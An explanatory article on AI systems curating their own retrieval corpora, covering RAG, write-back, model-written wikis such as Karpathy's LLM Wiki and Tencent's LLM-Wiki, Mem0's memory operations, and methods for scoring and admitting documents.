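# Can AI systems curate the document collections they retrieve from?

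## What does it mean for an AI system to curate its own retrieval corpus?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, an AI system that produces text. Before the model writes anything, a search program fetches relevant passages from a stored collection of documents, called the retrieval corpus, and adds them to the model's prompt. RAG lets a model answer from material that its training never covered, such as a company's internal documents, and lets a reader check the answer against the retrieved passages. A team of people usually maintains the corpus with some data-processing software. An AI system curates its own corpus when it takes on part of this work by admitting, writing, revising, or removing documents. A system that makes or proposes such changes is a curator.

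### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its name. Their corpus was a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018. They split every article into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all, and ran each passage through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers (a vector). The stored vectors form the index. When a question comes in, a component called the retriever turns it into a vector too and returns the few passages that match it best. The generator, a language model, then writes the answer from the question and those passages. In one of their two versions the arithmetic is

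$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ one of the $k$ retrieved passages. The factor $p_\eta(z \mid x)$ is the retriever's weight for a passage, and $p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that the generator writes $y$ with that passage in view. For a curator, two features of this formula matter. A document outside the corpus has no weight at all. And the weight of a document inside it depends on how well it fits the question; no term measures whether it is true.

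Current systems are more elaborate but follow the same basic structure. The textbook pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) first converts web pages, PDFs and tables into clean text and cuts it into slightly overlapping chunks. It then builds two kinds of index, one for exact words and one for meaning. The first finds things like an order number, and the second can match "how long do I have to send this back?" to a paragraph on refunds that shares almost none of those words. A slower, more accurate model re-orders the candidates, and the best go into the prompt with their source and date.

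Chinthala (2025), in *Bidirectional RAG*, calls conventional RAG systems "read-only" because developers fill the corpus once and the model only draws on it afterwards. *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) similarly describes RAG as a read-only step over a static corpus that keeps no state between questions. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026), the model plays no part in retrieval in RAG in the narrow sense, while in agentic RAG it chooses what to look up. Agentic RAG therefore gives the model more freedom in how it searches, but can leave the corpus unchanged.

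*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) describes a working system in which the model decides when to search and how to phrase the query, while a separate data pipeline keeps the corpus up to date. The pipeline collects and indexes help articles, learning content and product documentation, and retires old versions without deleting them. A pointer marks the latest snapshot of the collection, and search covers only that snapshot.

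### Four operations on a corpus

Suppose a support team has a policy file with the rule that customers can get a refund for 30 days. An AI curator has used this file to write a summary page for the support staff and an FAQ for customers. The team's chatbot answers from a corpus that contains all three documents.

A curator can do four things here. It admits a document when it adds one from outside, such as the policy file or a courier's notice about return labels. It writes when it composes a new document, as it did with the summary page and the FAQ. It updates when it revises a document already in the corpus, for instance because the company has shortened the refund period and the FAQ still gives the old one. It removes when it makes a document unavailable to the retriever, such as an FAQ entry on a gift card the company no longer sells.

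The operations go wrong in different ways. If the system admits a flawed document, it brings in someone else's mistake. When it writes text itself, it can introduce a mistake that no source contains. If it misses an update, the corpus keeps a statement that is no longer true. Wrongly removing text is probably the hardest error to notice, because the text is no longer there to check.

Chinthala gives a compact notation for the case in which a system adds its own answer to the corpus. Call the corpus at time $t$ $D_t$. For a question $q$ the retriever fetches passages $X$ from $D_t$, and the generator writes an answer $y$ from them. A check $A$ then accepts or rejects the answer:

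$$D_{t+1} = \begin{cases} W(D_t, y) & \text{if } A(y, X, q) = \text{accept} \\ D_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $W$ is the operation that writes $y$ into the corpus. Storing model-written text this way is called write-back. It creates a feedback loop, because $y$ was generated from $D_t$ and the retriever can now return it as evidence for the next question. Chinthala's formula covers only additions, but it is easy to extend to removals and updates. Removing a document $d$ gives $D_{t+1} = D_t \setminus \{d\}$, and an update removes the old version and adds the new one in a single step.

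Curating a corpus does not change the model itself. A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers set by training. Van Duijn and colleagues describe these models as frozen snapshots, because the weights cannot contain anything that appeared after the training text was fixed. Updating the weights takes further training, whereas a corpus can be edited directly. Lewis and colleagues tested how changing the corpus affects a model's answers. They listed 82 world leaders whose positions had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and put questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" to the same model with an index from each date. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 leaders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When the index and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%.

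Lewis and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage. They also point out that people can read and edit such a memory because it is plain text. But the mismatched runs also matter for curation, because they show how closely the answers followed whatever index the model had, even an outdated one. Some knowledge did come from the model's weights, since on Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, it was right 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

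### Raw sources and derived documents

The policy file is a raw source, which means that it came from outside and the curator may read it but not change it. The summary page and the FAQ are derived documents because the curator wrote them. The curator can also write a derived document from another derived document. If the curator had written the FAQ from the summary page without opening the policy file, the FAQ would have repeated any error in the summary.

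If raw sources are kept unchanged, derived documents can always be checked against them. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) describes SOMEM, a system that enforces this in software. SOMEM lets a model reorganise files of notes, but holds every edit in a staging area until automatic checks have confirmed, among other things, that the source records are unchanged and that references and links still point to something that exists. If an edit fails, the notes stay as they were. The checks named here test structure, so a well-formed note that gives the wrong refund period would pass them.

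*Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) describes a deployed system for business customers that keeps the same separation in a different way. When a user's feedback corrects an answer, the system writes a short new fact and stores it alongside the customer's documents, which it does not edit. It then runs test questions and rewords the fact until search reliably finds it. The paper contrasts this with STACKFEED, a 2025 system that edits the existing documents based on expert feedback. Adding a separate fact leaves the old wrong sentence in the corpus, where it can compete with its correction, while editing the document directly removes the original wording unless somebody kept a copy. Other designs, including the so-called LLM wiki, put most of the effort into a large body of derived pages.

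### Memory stores

Much of the evidence on curation comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and keep notes about their own conversations and work. Such a memory store is a retrieval corpus in the sense used here, because the agent searches it and the results go into the prompt. *H-Mem* (2026) treats memory as a kind of external information that is natural to use for RAG. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that agent memory and RAG share vector indexes and semantic search, and that the boundary between them has blurred. But instead of encyclopedia articles, a memory store holds records of tool use, corrections from users and half-finished plans (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026).

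This upkeep is also familiar from memory research. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) defines it as a function that turns the store at time $t$ into the store at $t+1$ through six actions: store, update, summarize, link, evict and delete. These fit the four operations fairly well, since summarizing is writing, and evicting and deleting are both removal. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) has a comparable list, in which merging similar entries is a separate operation. Memory researchers have had to study upkeep because a memory store needs it constantly, whereas conventional RAG, as *Does Memory Need Graphs?* (2026) observes, indexes raw documents that seldom change.

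Results from a memory store may not hold for a company's documents, and one obvious concern is size. LoCoMo, a common test of agent memory, has 50 dialogues that average about 300 turns and 18,000 tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one), while the 2020 Wikipedia corpus had roughly 2.1 billion words. *Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) could compare retrieval with having the model read the whole dialogue, which nobody can do with two billion words. With GPT-5 nano as the reader, reading the whole dialogue scored 38.4 out of 100 on word overlap with the reference answer, ordinary retrieval scored 38.9, and the paper's organised memory scored 50.0. Organisation therefore helped even when everything fit in the prompt.

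The same paper gives a reason transfer may also fail in the other direction. A dialogue is one coherent stream with many near-duplicates, so ordinary search returns the same thing several times and misses the small update that determines the answer. A large mixed collection has less of this problem, so a method that struggles on dialogues might do better there.

Memory stores and company collections also differ in two ways that are less a matter of measurement. First, memory stores hold many personal facts, such as a user's diet or home town, for which the user is the only authority, while a refund rule has an official text. Second, a memory store usually has a single writer, the agent, so if two notes disagree, the most likely explanations are that something changed or that the agent made a mistake. In a company's collection, the sales and legal departments may both have written about refunds,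 each with some right to do so, and a curator has to know whose document counts, which tests on a single-writer store do not check.

### How much the curator may do alone

Researchers have graded machine autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Its main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before each step, and can let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

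For a corpus, there are four degrees, depending on whether a person reviews a change and whether they do so before or after the retriever can serve it.

| Degree of autonomy | What happens to a new FAQ entry on refunds |
|---|---|
| Proposes only | The curator suggests the entry; a member of staff makes any change by hand. |
| Acts after approval | The curator drafts the entry; once a member of staff approves it, software puts it in the corpus. |
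| Acts, with later review | The entry goes live at once; a member of staff checks it afterwards and can reverse it. |
| Acts unreviewed | The entry goes live and nobody checks it. |

The important distinction is between approving an entry before it goes live and reviewing it afterward. If an entry goes live unreviewed, the chatbot can repeat its errors to customers, and the curator can base further documents on it, until the review is done. A team can set different rules for different kinds of change. For example, it could let a curator fix typing errors without review but require approval for every removal.

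*Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that serves the support queue of a service for A/B tests, which are experiments that compare two versions of a product. In one case, a user reported that a long-running analysis job had disappeared. The agent offered plausible explanations from the documentation, but all were wrong. The engineer on duty knew that a patch had reset the machine and that the restarted job faced a time limit that no document mentioned. The system compares the agent's reply with the engineer's, records the missing limit as a gap, and drafts a correction to the documentation, which a person has to approve. Here the system curates by revising the official documents themselves, based on the engineers' replies.

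Over 43 days the system processed 499 support tickets and found 92 gaps in the documentation. It drafted each correction in under five minutes, but fixing the gaps evidently took longer. Although its tracker marks all 92 as fixed, most of those marks came in one batch at the end of the period, and only seven gaps have a labelled change in the documentation's history.

### Reading the scores

Four measures recur in the experiments on curation. Suppose 16 of the 1,000 documents in a corpus are stale, and a curator flags 10 documents as stale, 8 of them correctly.

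- Accuracy is the share of all judgments that are correct, here 990 out of 1,000, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that really are stale, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.
- Recall is the share of stale documents that the curator flagged, here 8 out of 16, or 50%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which here gives about 62%.

A curator that never flagged anything would still be 98.4% accurate, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when the items it should flag are rare. Papers on question answering also use F1 to measure the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer, and the score quoted above for the LoCoMo dialogues is this kind of F1.

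Accuracy also depends on which assertions are counted. Masoero reports that 81.1% of the agent's verifiable assertions (245 of 302) were correct, as judged by three language models that compared them with the engineers' replies. But the agent made 1,121 assertions in total, and the engineers' short replies neither confirmed nor contradicted most of them. If every unverified assertion counts as an error, accuracy drops to 21.9%. Masoero thinks most of the unverified assertions are probably fine, but this can't be determined from the replies.

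## How do systems that write and maintain their own knowledge base work?

A curator has the most influence over a corpus when it writes the documents itself. In some recent systems, people supply only the raw sources, and a language model writes nearly every page the system later uses to answer questions.

### Karpathy's LLM Wiki

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy popularised this approach in *LLM Wiki* (2026), a short note he posted online in April. He objects that nothing accumulates in ordinary RAG. If a question needs facts from five documents, the model has to find and combine them again each time somebody asks. He proposes that the model do this work once, when a document arrives, and keep the result as a wiki, a folder of linked text files.

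The design has three layers. The raw sources are at the bottom, and above them is a wiki of summaries, comparisons, and pages on particular people, products or ideas, written and maintained entirely by the model. The third layer is a rules file that describes the wiki's structure and the steps the model should follow when it adds a source or answers a question. The user and the model revise this file together as they find out what works. The note leaves it to each builder to protect the raw sources from edits, which SOMEM does in software.

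Three operations maintain the wiki. Suppose the support team manages its corpus this way, and the company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14.

- **Ingest.** A member of staff adds the new policy to the raw sources. The model reads it, discusses the main points with the user, writes a summary page, and revises the other pages that the change affects, such as those on gift cards and holiday returns. It also updates an index, which describes every page in one line, and adds an entry to a log. Karpathy reckons that a single source might touch 10 to 15 pages.
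- **Query.** Someone asks a question. The model reads the index, opens the pages that look relevant, and answers with citations. If the answer is worth keeping, say a comparison of refund rules in different countries, the model can file it in the wiki as a new page.
- **Lint.** Programmers use this word for an automatic check of code for likely mistakes. Here the user asks the model from time to time to look through the wiki for contradictions, claims that a newer source has overtaken, pages with no incoming links, and topics that lack a page. This is when the model should catch any page that still promises 30 days.

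Filing answers is a form of write-back, which creates a feedback loop. Karpathy says he prefers to add sources one at a time and read the edits, but the pattern also allows adding large batches with less supervision.

Karpathy favours the pattern mainly because it saves labour. He thinks people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the benefit. A model does not get bored and can edit 15 files in one pass, so he expects upkeep to take almost no effort. He may be right, but his note is a design sketch with no evaluation, and he calls it "intentionally abstract". His remark that an index file is enough for about 100 sources and some hundreds of pages comes from experience rather than a test.

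Other people have since built such wikis, and some describe them in the comments under Karpathy's note. One user sorts contradictions into three grades, and any contradiction of the worst grade stops the ingest until the user resolves it by hand. To save money, the same user runs the model's part of the lint only on changed pages and the pages linked to them, but says that a contradiction between two old pages can then go unnoticed until the next full sweep. Another user, with about 7,500 notes, says that one linking pass cut the share of pages without incoming links from about 31% to 19%.

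Filing answers back into the wiki seems to be the step builders most often omit. *Knowledge Compounding* (2026) reviews the code of several open-source versions and finds that none writes search results back. (The paper presents a system that does, so this finding favors its own proposal.) A case in *Beyond Memory* (2026) shows why someone should check such a wiki's claims about itself. One wiki contained two claims of complete coverage, 20 out of 20, but an audit found evidence for only 14 answers in one case and 12 in the other. A second attempt raised both counts to 18.

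### Tencent's LLM-Wiki

A team at WeChat, Tencent's messaging service, built and tested a system based on the pattern, called LLM-Wiki. Ming, Li and colleagues (2026) published it in May in *Retrieval as Reasoning*.

The system compiles its corpus into a wiki one passage at a time. For each passage, the model picks up to five existing pages that the passage might affect, then writes new pages and edits old ones. Every page has a fixed format: alternative names and tags, a one-line summary, key facts, links to related pages, and source references. A separate part of the wiki holds the original texts and short digests of them. The system produced 5,825 knowledge pages from the 3,440 passages of one test corpus.

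An agent answers questions using two tools. One searches the wiki, checking page names, aliases and tags before the text. The other opens pages or directory lists. Ming and colleagues give the example "When did John V, Prince of Anhalt-Zerbst's father die?" The date is in a passage about the father, Ernest I, which may not mention John, so a search for passages that resemble the question can easily miss it. In the wiki, John's page links to Ernest's with the note "father of John V". The agent finds John's page, follows the link, and reads that Ernest died on 12 June 1516. It stops when it judges the evidence sufficient, when several searches in a row return nothing, or when it reaches its limit of 15 tool calls.

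### The Error Book

A model that writes thousands of pages will make mistakes, and it tends to make the same ones repeatedly. LLM-Wiki keeps a file of them called the Error Book. Each entry goes through five stages, which are easiest to follow with a link to a page that does not exist:

1. **Discover.** After each batch of passages, ordinary code checks the structure of the pages and finds the broken link. A language model checks the content, by comparing facts with the sources that the page cites and by looking for contradictions in a sample of related pages.
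2. **Attribute.** The system records a cause: the model assumed that the page existed and did not look at the index.
3. **Constrain.** It turns the cause into a rule in plain language, in this case never to link to a page that the index does not list.
4. **Inject.** It adds every open rule to the prompt for the next batches.
5. **Verify and close.** Every ten batches it checks the affected pages again, and it closes the entry if the error has gone.

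Rules only help with pages the model hasn't written yet, so the system also repairs existing ones. Code fixes broken links, stray formatting and index errors after every batch. At longer intervals, a model fixes problems that require reading the pages, such as missing pages, unsupported facts and contradictions. After the whole corpus has been added, the two kinds of repair alternate for three more rounds, because one repair can introduce another error.

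The two layers act at different times. In Ming and colleagues' published algorithm, code repairs an update before it enters the wiki. An update with an unsupported fact still enters, and the fact stays there until the next model repair. In a live system, the agent could use that fact in an answer in the meantime.

Most of the errors the system found in four wikis were structural. Each column below gives the share of all detected errors in one wiki.

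| Error | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | AuthTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to a page that does not exist | 63.8% | 62.5% | 55.8% | 29.1% |
| Badly formed source reference | 20.5% | 18.9% | 22.3% | 28.5% |
| Missing section | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 9.1% |
| Edit to a page the model had not selected | 3.5% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Index does not match the files | 2.2% | 2.5% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
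| Fact without support in its source | 5.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 12.7% |
| Contradiction between pages | 1.9% | 3.1% | 2.6% | 7.3% |

The pages may still contain many false statements. Code can find every broken link, but the search for contradictions covers only a sample, and a model that checks facts will miss some errors. Ming and colleagues also give shares without totals, so readers cannot work out from the table how many of a wiki's statements are wrong. The last two rows matter most for a refund policy, and they make up between 8% and 20% of what the system caught.

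### Does the wiki give better answers?

Three of the tests (HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA) use multi-hop questions, which need facts from more than one passage. Ming and colleagues took the first 500 questions from each and built the corpus from the passages that come with them. Every method used the same corpus and answering model, GLM-5.1. The strongest competitor was LightRAG, which searches a graph of entities and topics that a model has extracted from the text. The scores are F1 for word overlap, and the last three rows show the results for LLM-Wiki with one part removed at a time.

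| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0.551 | 0.456 | 0.638 |
| Ordinary RAG, search by meaning | 0.764 | 0.611 | 0.815 |
| LightRAG | 0.819 | 0.659 | 0.847 |
| LLM-Wiki | 0.839 | 0.739 | 0.911 |
| LLM-Wiki without the Error Book | 0.801 | 0.699 | 0.877 |
| Same agent, original passages in place of the wiki | 0.778 | 0.669 | 0.844 |
| Wiki with a single search and no link-following | 0.722 | 0.601 | 0.789 |

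LLM-Wiki scored highest on all three benchmarks, but the comparison with the other methods is uneven because its agent could make up to 15 tool calls while ordinary RAG searched once. The fairest comparison is with the same agent using the original passages instead of the wiki, with the same limit on calls. LLM-Wiki scored 6 to 7 points higher than that agent. This is more than half of its lead over ordinary RAG on each benchmark, so the compiled pages themselves do seem to help.

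Model-written pages help only an agent that can move between them. When limited to a single search, the wiki scored below ordinary RAG on every benchmark. A team that replaced its documents with such pages but kept its old search program might well get worse answers.

Removing the Error Book lowered scores by 3.4 to 4.0 points, which put the wiki behind LightRAG on HotpotQA. This version had neither the rules nor the repairs, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that the Error Book makes pages more truthful, because broken links were by far the most common error on these three corpora, and an agent that depends on links will do better when they work.

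Some of the same Tencent researchers built the fourth test, AuthTrace, which has questions about 860 writings by five modern Chinese prose writers. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers. LLM-Wiki scored 70.4% overall, against 68.3% for HippoRAG 2, a system that links facts in a graph. LLM-Wiki led on questions that needed two or three documents (64.6% to 59.6%) and led by more on those that needed four or more (55.4% to 46.5%), but it trailed on questions that needed only one (76.0% to 78.3%). Ming and colleagues suggest that the wiki's condensed pages sometimes leave out a small detail from the original article. Three of the researchers also graded 240 of the answers without knowing which system had produced them. They agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 89.6% and ranked the systems in the same order.

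For the support team, a wiki would be good for "How do our refund rules differ between countries?" and slightly worse for "What does clause 4 say about opened software?" The raw policy is still there, so the team could keep both kinds of document in the search.

### What it costs

LLM-Wiki answered in 14.9 seconds on average on HotpotQA, 27.1 on MuSiQue and 15.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Ordinary RAG took about the same time, and LightRAG took between 40 and 51 seconds. These times reflect more than retrieval, since the model without documents was slower than LLM-Wiki on all three datasets, apparently because it reasoned for longer. Ming and colleagues give no figure for the cost of building the wiki, saying only that it is higher than for ordinary indexing and is spread over later questions.

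*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) measured the token use of a wiki and of ordinary RAG on 13 questions about 24 research papers. Claude Opus 4.7 did all the writing for both systems. Cochran registered his predictions before anyone had scored an answer. He expected the wiki to take more tokens to build but fewer to use. The wiki did take roughly a hundred times as many tokens to build as RAG, but it also took about 21 times as many per question, because the agent browsed through it for up to 30 turns. At those rates, the wiki never makes up for the tokens used to build it, however many questions people ask.

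Cochran's wiki did score much higher for connecting findings from different papers, with two language models grading the answers. But a version of RAG that splits a question into parts and searches for each closed about 94% of the gap with the wiki on the synthesis questions, at a lower cost. That is hard to reconcile with the 6 to 7 points that Tencent's wiki added for the same agent. Cochran's comparison was exploratory and used only four synthesis questions. Ming and colleagues used 1,500 questions with fixed reference answers, but they were testing their own product. I would give the larger test more weight on whether compiled pages help, and Cochran's more weight on cost, because Ming and colleagues measured only time.

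By contrast, another study that Cochran cites found that its wiki used a fraction of the text that RAG put into the prompt. That system retrieved wiki pages directly, without an agent browsing through them. The amount of text needed to answer a question therefore depends a good deal on how the system reads its wiki. The near-zero upkeep Karpathy describes doesn't include this reading or the work of compiling the wiki in the first place.

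### From construction to upkeep

All these tests cover a wiki that a model has just built from a fixed set of documents, so no policy changed and nobody withdrew a source during them. None of the seven error types in the Error Book covers a page that was correct when the model wrote it but has since gone out of date. Ming and colleagues leave outdated facts to future work, along with wikis of tens of thousands of pages, where they expect the directory lists to become unwieldy. The results are good evidence that a model can build a useful wiki, but little evidence of what that wiki would be like after three years of edits. Repeated rewriting also has its own risks.

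*EvoWiki* (2026) comes closer to the problem because it works with meeting records, where later meetings overturn earlier decisions. It keeps a wiki of the current state and overwrites it as decisions change. Of the 212 errors the paper analyses, 54.2% occurred while the model was writing the wiki and the rest while it was reading it. The most common error was failing to copy a fact from the meeting (27.4%), and another 15.1% were failures to overwrite an old state. The paper found no case in which the system looked up the wrong page.

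### Mem0 and the choice among four operations

Mem0, a widely used memory system for AI agents, makes the decision to overwrite explicit. Its notes are single facts, such as "The user is vegetarian", and the version that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, described handles each new message in two phases. First a model reads the latest exchange, a summary of the conversation and the ten messages before it, and extracts facts that seem worth keeping. Then, for each fact, the system finds the ten most similar notes in the store and shows them to the model, which chooses one of four operations:

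| Operation | When the model should choose it | Example, if the store says "The user is vegetarian" |
|---|---|---|
| ADD | No existing note covers the fact | "I'm allergic to nuts." |
| UPDATE | The fact adds to an existing note | "I don't eat dairy either." |
| DELETE | The fact contradicts an existing note | "I've gone back to eating meat." |
| NOOP (no operation) | The store needs no change | "I'm vegetarian, as I said." |

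The model decides what to do with the notes, without a separate rule or classifier. It receives only the ten most similar notes, so a contradictory note outside those ten stays in the store.

Chhikara and colleagues, who work on Mem0, tested it on ten LoCoMo dialogues of about 26,000 tokens each. A language model judged 66.9% of its answers correct, compared with 61.0% for the best ordinary RAG system and 72.9% for a model that read the entire dialogue. Mem0 was faster than the model that read everything, with 95% of its answers arriving within 1.4 seconds, compared with 17.1 seconds.

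In *LEDGER*, Islam, Shuvo and colleagues (2026) tested a later open-source release of Mem0 that still let the model update and delete notes. They simulated programmers who tell a coding agent about their projects, such as which database a service runs on, and later change their minds. An update in Mem0 overwrites the old note, so the old value is lost. Mem0 correctly answered 27 of 93 questions about what had been true at an earlier date, while a model with the full history correctly answered 74. In 18 cases, a fact still reached the answering model after a user had asked the agent to forget it. The test sent these requests only through Mem0's ordinary update step, so another set-up might do better.

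Islam and colleagues also ran a 540-day simulation, the closest thing here to a test of long-term maintenance. Mem0's accuracy started at 78.3% and stayed between 56% and 63% from the fourth of eight checkpoints onward. The model with the full history also declined, from 89.4% to 70.5%. Islam and colleagues built a rival to Mem0 and based the test on the same trust rules their own system follows, so the test may exaggerate Mem0's deficit. On LongMemEval, an outside benchmark of long chat histories, Mem0 scored 71.0%, within the margin of error of their best system.

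By then Mem0 itself had stopped updating and deleting notes. According to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026), updates sometimes erased key information and deletions sometimes removed facts that mattered later. Since April 2026 the system has only added notes. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, it keeps both facts, and the answering model has to work out which is current. Mem0 reports that its LongMemEval score rose from 67.8% to 94.4%, but the release also changed the search method, so the gain can't be attributed to the add-only rule alone. The old score is close to what Islam and colleagues found. The new one comes from the company's paid platform, and Mem0 warns that the open-source version will not match it exactly.

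The newest independent test, *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026), compares open-source releases of Mem0 from before and after the change. It gave each system facts that had changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and then asked for the current value. The comparison covers 150 facts and used a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, both to run Mem0 and to answer from its notes. The test was run once with the subject's full name in every statement and once with a short form, such as a surname, in later statements.

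| System | Correct answers, full names | Correct answers, short names |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 0.1.118 (model may update) | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 (no updates) | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Plain store that keeps every statement | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Store that always replaces the old value correctly | 100% | 95.3% |

Neither design is clearly better. The older release did better with full names and worse with short ones, and both fell far short of a store that replaces old values without error. Murshed found that some of the older release's mistakes occurred because an update carried out by Qwen could attach the new statement's label to a note but leave the old text unchanged. In the full-name version, the top note had the label of the current fact 91.3% of the time, but its text gave the current value only 57.3% of the time. When Murshed used GLM-4.6 instead, it did rewrite the text. The outcome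 of an UPDATE therefore depends on the model that carries it out as well as on the design.

Showing dates may be a simple remedy for a store that only adds statements. In a larger run on 468 facts, the same Qwen model answered 55.8% of questions correctly from a plain store that kept every statement, and 95.9% when each statement came with its year. Neither release of Mem0 returns the date from which a fact held, so a model that reads Mem0's notes cannot use this method.

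## Can an AI system choose which documents to admit and which to remove?

Mem0's developers stopped letting it delete notes because it sometimes deleted facts that mattered later. But if a corpus only grows, more and more documents compete for the few places in the prompt. A document is worth including if it is useful, adds something the system lacks, and comes from a trustworthy source. Researchers have mostly studied these criteria one at a time, but a document that does well on one can fail another badly.

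### Which documents improve the answers?

The simplest way to measure a document's usefulness is to remove it from the corpus and ask the same questions again. If accuracy drops, the document was helping. This test, called leave-one-out, fails when two documents contain the same fact. For example, if a company's 30-day refund rule is in both its policy file and its FAQ, its chatbot still answers correctly when either one is removed, so both score zero. A curator that deleted every document with a score of zero would delete both and lose the rule.

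Lyu, Grafberger and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Data Importance Learning*, scored documents across many possible versions of the corpus instead. Each document $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a randomly drawn version contains it. If $U(S)$ is the model's accuracy on a set of questions with known answers when the corpus is $S$, then the expected accuracy over all versions of the corpus $D$ is

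$$\tilde{U}(w) = \sum_{S \subseteq D} U(S) \prod_{i \in S} w_i \prod_{i \notin S} (1 - w_i)$$

The algorithm starts with every weight at 0.5 and adjusts them step by step to raise this expected accuracy. A document's weight goes up if adding it improves the answers on average. At the start, half of the drawn versions lack the FAQ, and in those the policy file gets credit for the refund rule. The sum has far too many terms to calculate directly, but the algorithm can skip nearly all of the terms because a document can affect an answer only if it ranks among the top few results. On an ordinary four-core computer, one round of updates for 100 million documents took 6.3 seconds. That time apparently excludes the slower earlier step, in which the model writes an answer from each document.

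Lyu and colleagues tested the method with GPT-JT, a small model even for 2023, on 70 types of factual question, such as who wrote a given book. They fetched 50 web pages per question and scored whole websites, so that a score could also apply to pages that had not been retrieved for any test question. Dropping the low-scoring sites removed 71.5% of the corpus on average. Accuracy rose from 33.3% to 37.7% according to the paper's text, or 39.2% according to its results table. Leave-one-out reached 35.8%.

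The team learned separate weights for each type of question, and a site that never helps with questions about authors may be the best one for places of death, so the result does not mean that seven in ten web pages are useless. A support team's questions are more mixed and change over the year. If nobody has asked about a product recall yet, the recall notice does not affect results on the test questions, and the method could remove it.

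A newer method, *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), scores the documents behind a single answer so that AI search engines can pay publishers fairly. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, which credits each document with the average improvement it brings when documents are added in random order. To make this practical to compute, a language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each document supports each point. Only the best support for a point counts towards the total. Suppose the policy file supports the refund rule with a score of 0.9 and the FAQ with 0.6. Each document gets half of the first 0.6, and the policy file also gets the remaining 0.3, so the credits are 0.6 and 0.3. Leave-one-out would have given 0.3 and 0.

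On MuSiQue, the documents this method chose overlapped closely with those chosen by human annotators (0.88 on a scale where 1 is identical), and it used 5.4% of the tokens that an exact calculation needed. Because the method needs no reference answers, a curator could add up each document's credit over thousands of real questions. Without reference answers, however, the method also credits a false document that supports a false answer.

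Usefulness also depends on the model that reads the document. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define a passage's utility as the gain in accuracy over answering without it:

$$u(d; L, q) = \text{Acc}(L(q, d)) - \text{Acc}(L(q, \emptyset))$$

where $L$ is the model, $q$ the question and $d$ the passage. They tested four models. On Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 58.1% correctly with the top 20 search results, 70.5% with passages that people had marked as relevant, and 80.3% with the passages that had a positive utility for that model. The last figure is a ceiling, because finding those passages required the right answers. Every model did best with its own passages, second best with those people had chosen, and worst with passages selected for a different model. If a company deletes everything its current model cannot use,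 it may regret this when it changes models.

### A-MAC: an admission gate for memories

An admission gate decides before anyone has asked a question, so it must predict whether a document will be useful. *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes A-MAC, a gate developed at the software company Workday for an agent's memory store. It gives each candidate memory five scores between 0 and 1 and admits the memory if their weighted sum reaches a threshold. The team learned the weights and the threshold from examples labeled as worth keeping or not. The last column shows how far F1 fell when they removed each score.

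| Score | How A-MAC calculates it | Fall in F1 without it |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Rules give lasting facts, such as a preference, more than passing moods | 0.107 |
| Novelty | One minus the similarity to the closest stored memory | 0.028 |
| Utility | A language model rates how likely future conversations are to need it | 0.023 |
| Confidence | Word overlap with the conversation it came from | 0.015 |
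| Recency | Falls with the time since somebody mentioned it | 0.013 |

On LoCoMo dialogues, A-MAC had a recall of 97.2%, a precision of 41.7% and an F1 of 0.583. It stored nearly all the useful memories, but more than half of what it stored was not useful. The best competitor, A-mem, had an F1 of 0.541. A filter that admits nearly everything does almost as well as either system. On the validation data, the lowest threshold missed no useful memory and gave an F1 of 0.529, compared with 0.571 for the best threshold.

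Most of the gain came from simple rules about the type of information. The language model's rating took 97.6% of the 2.6 seconds that A-MAC needed per memory, and contributed 0.023. This suggests that, for a company's documents, a short list of admissible types that includes signed policies but excludes meeting chatter might work better than asking a model whether a file looks useful.

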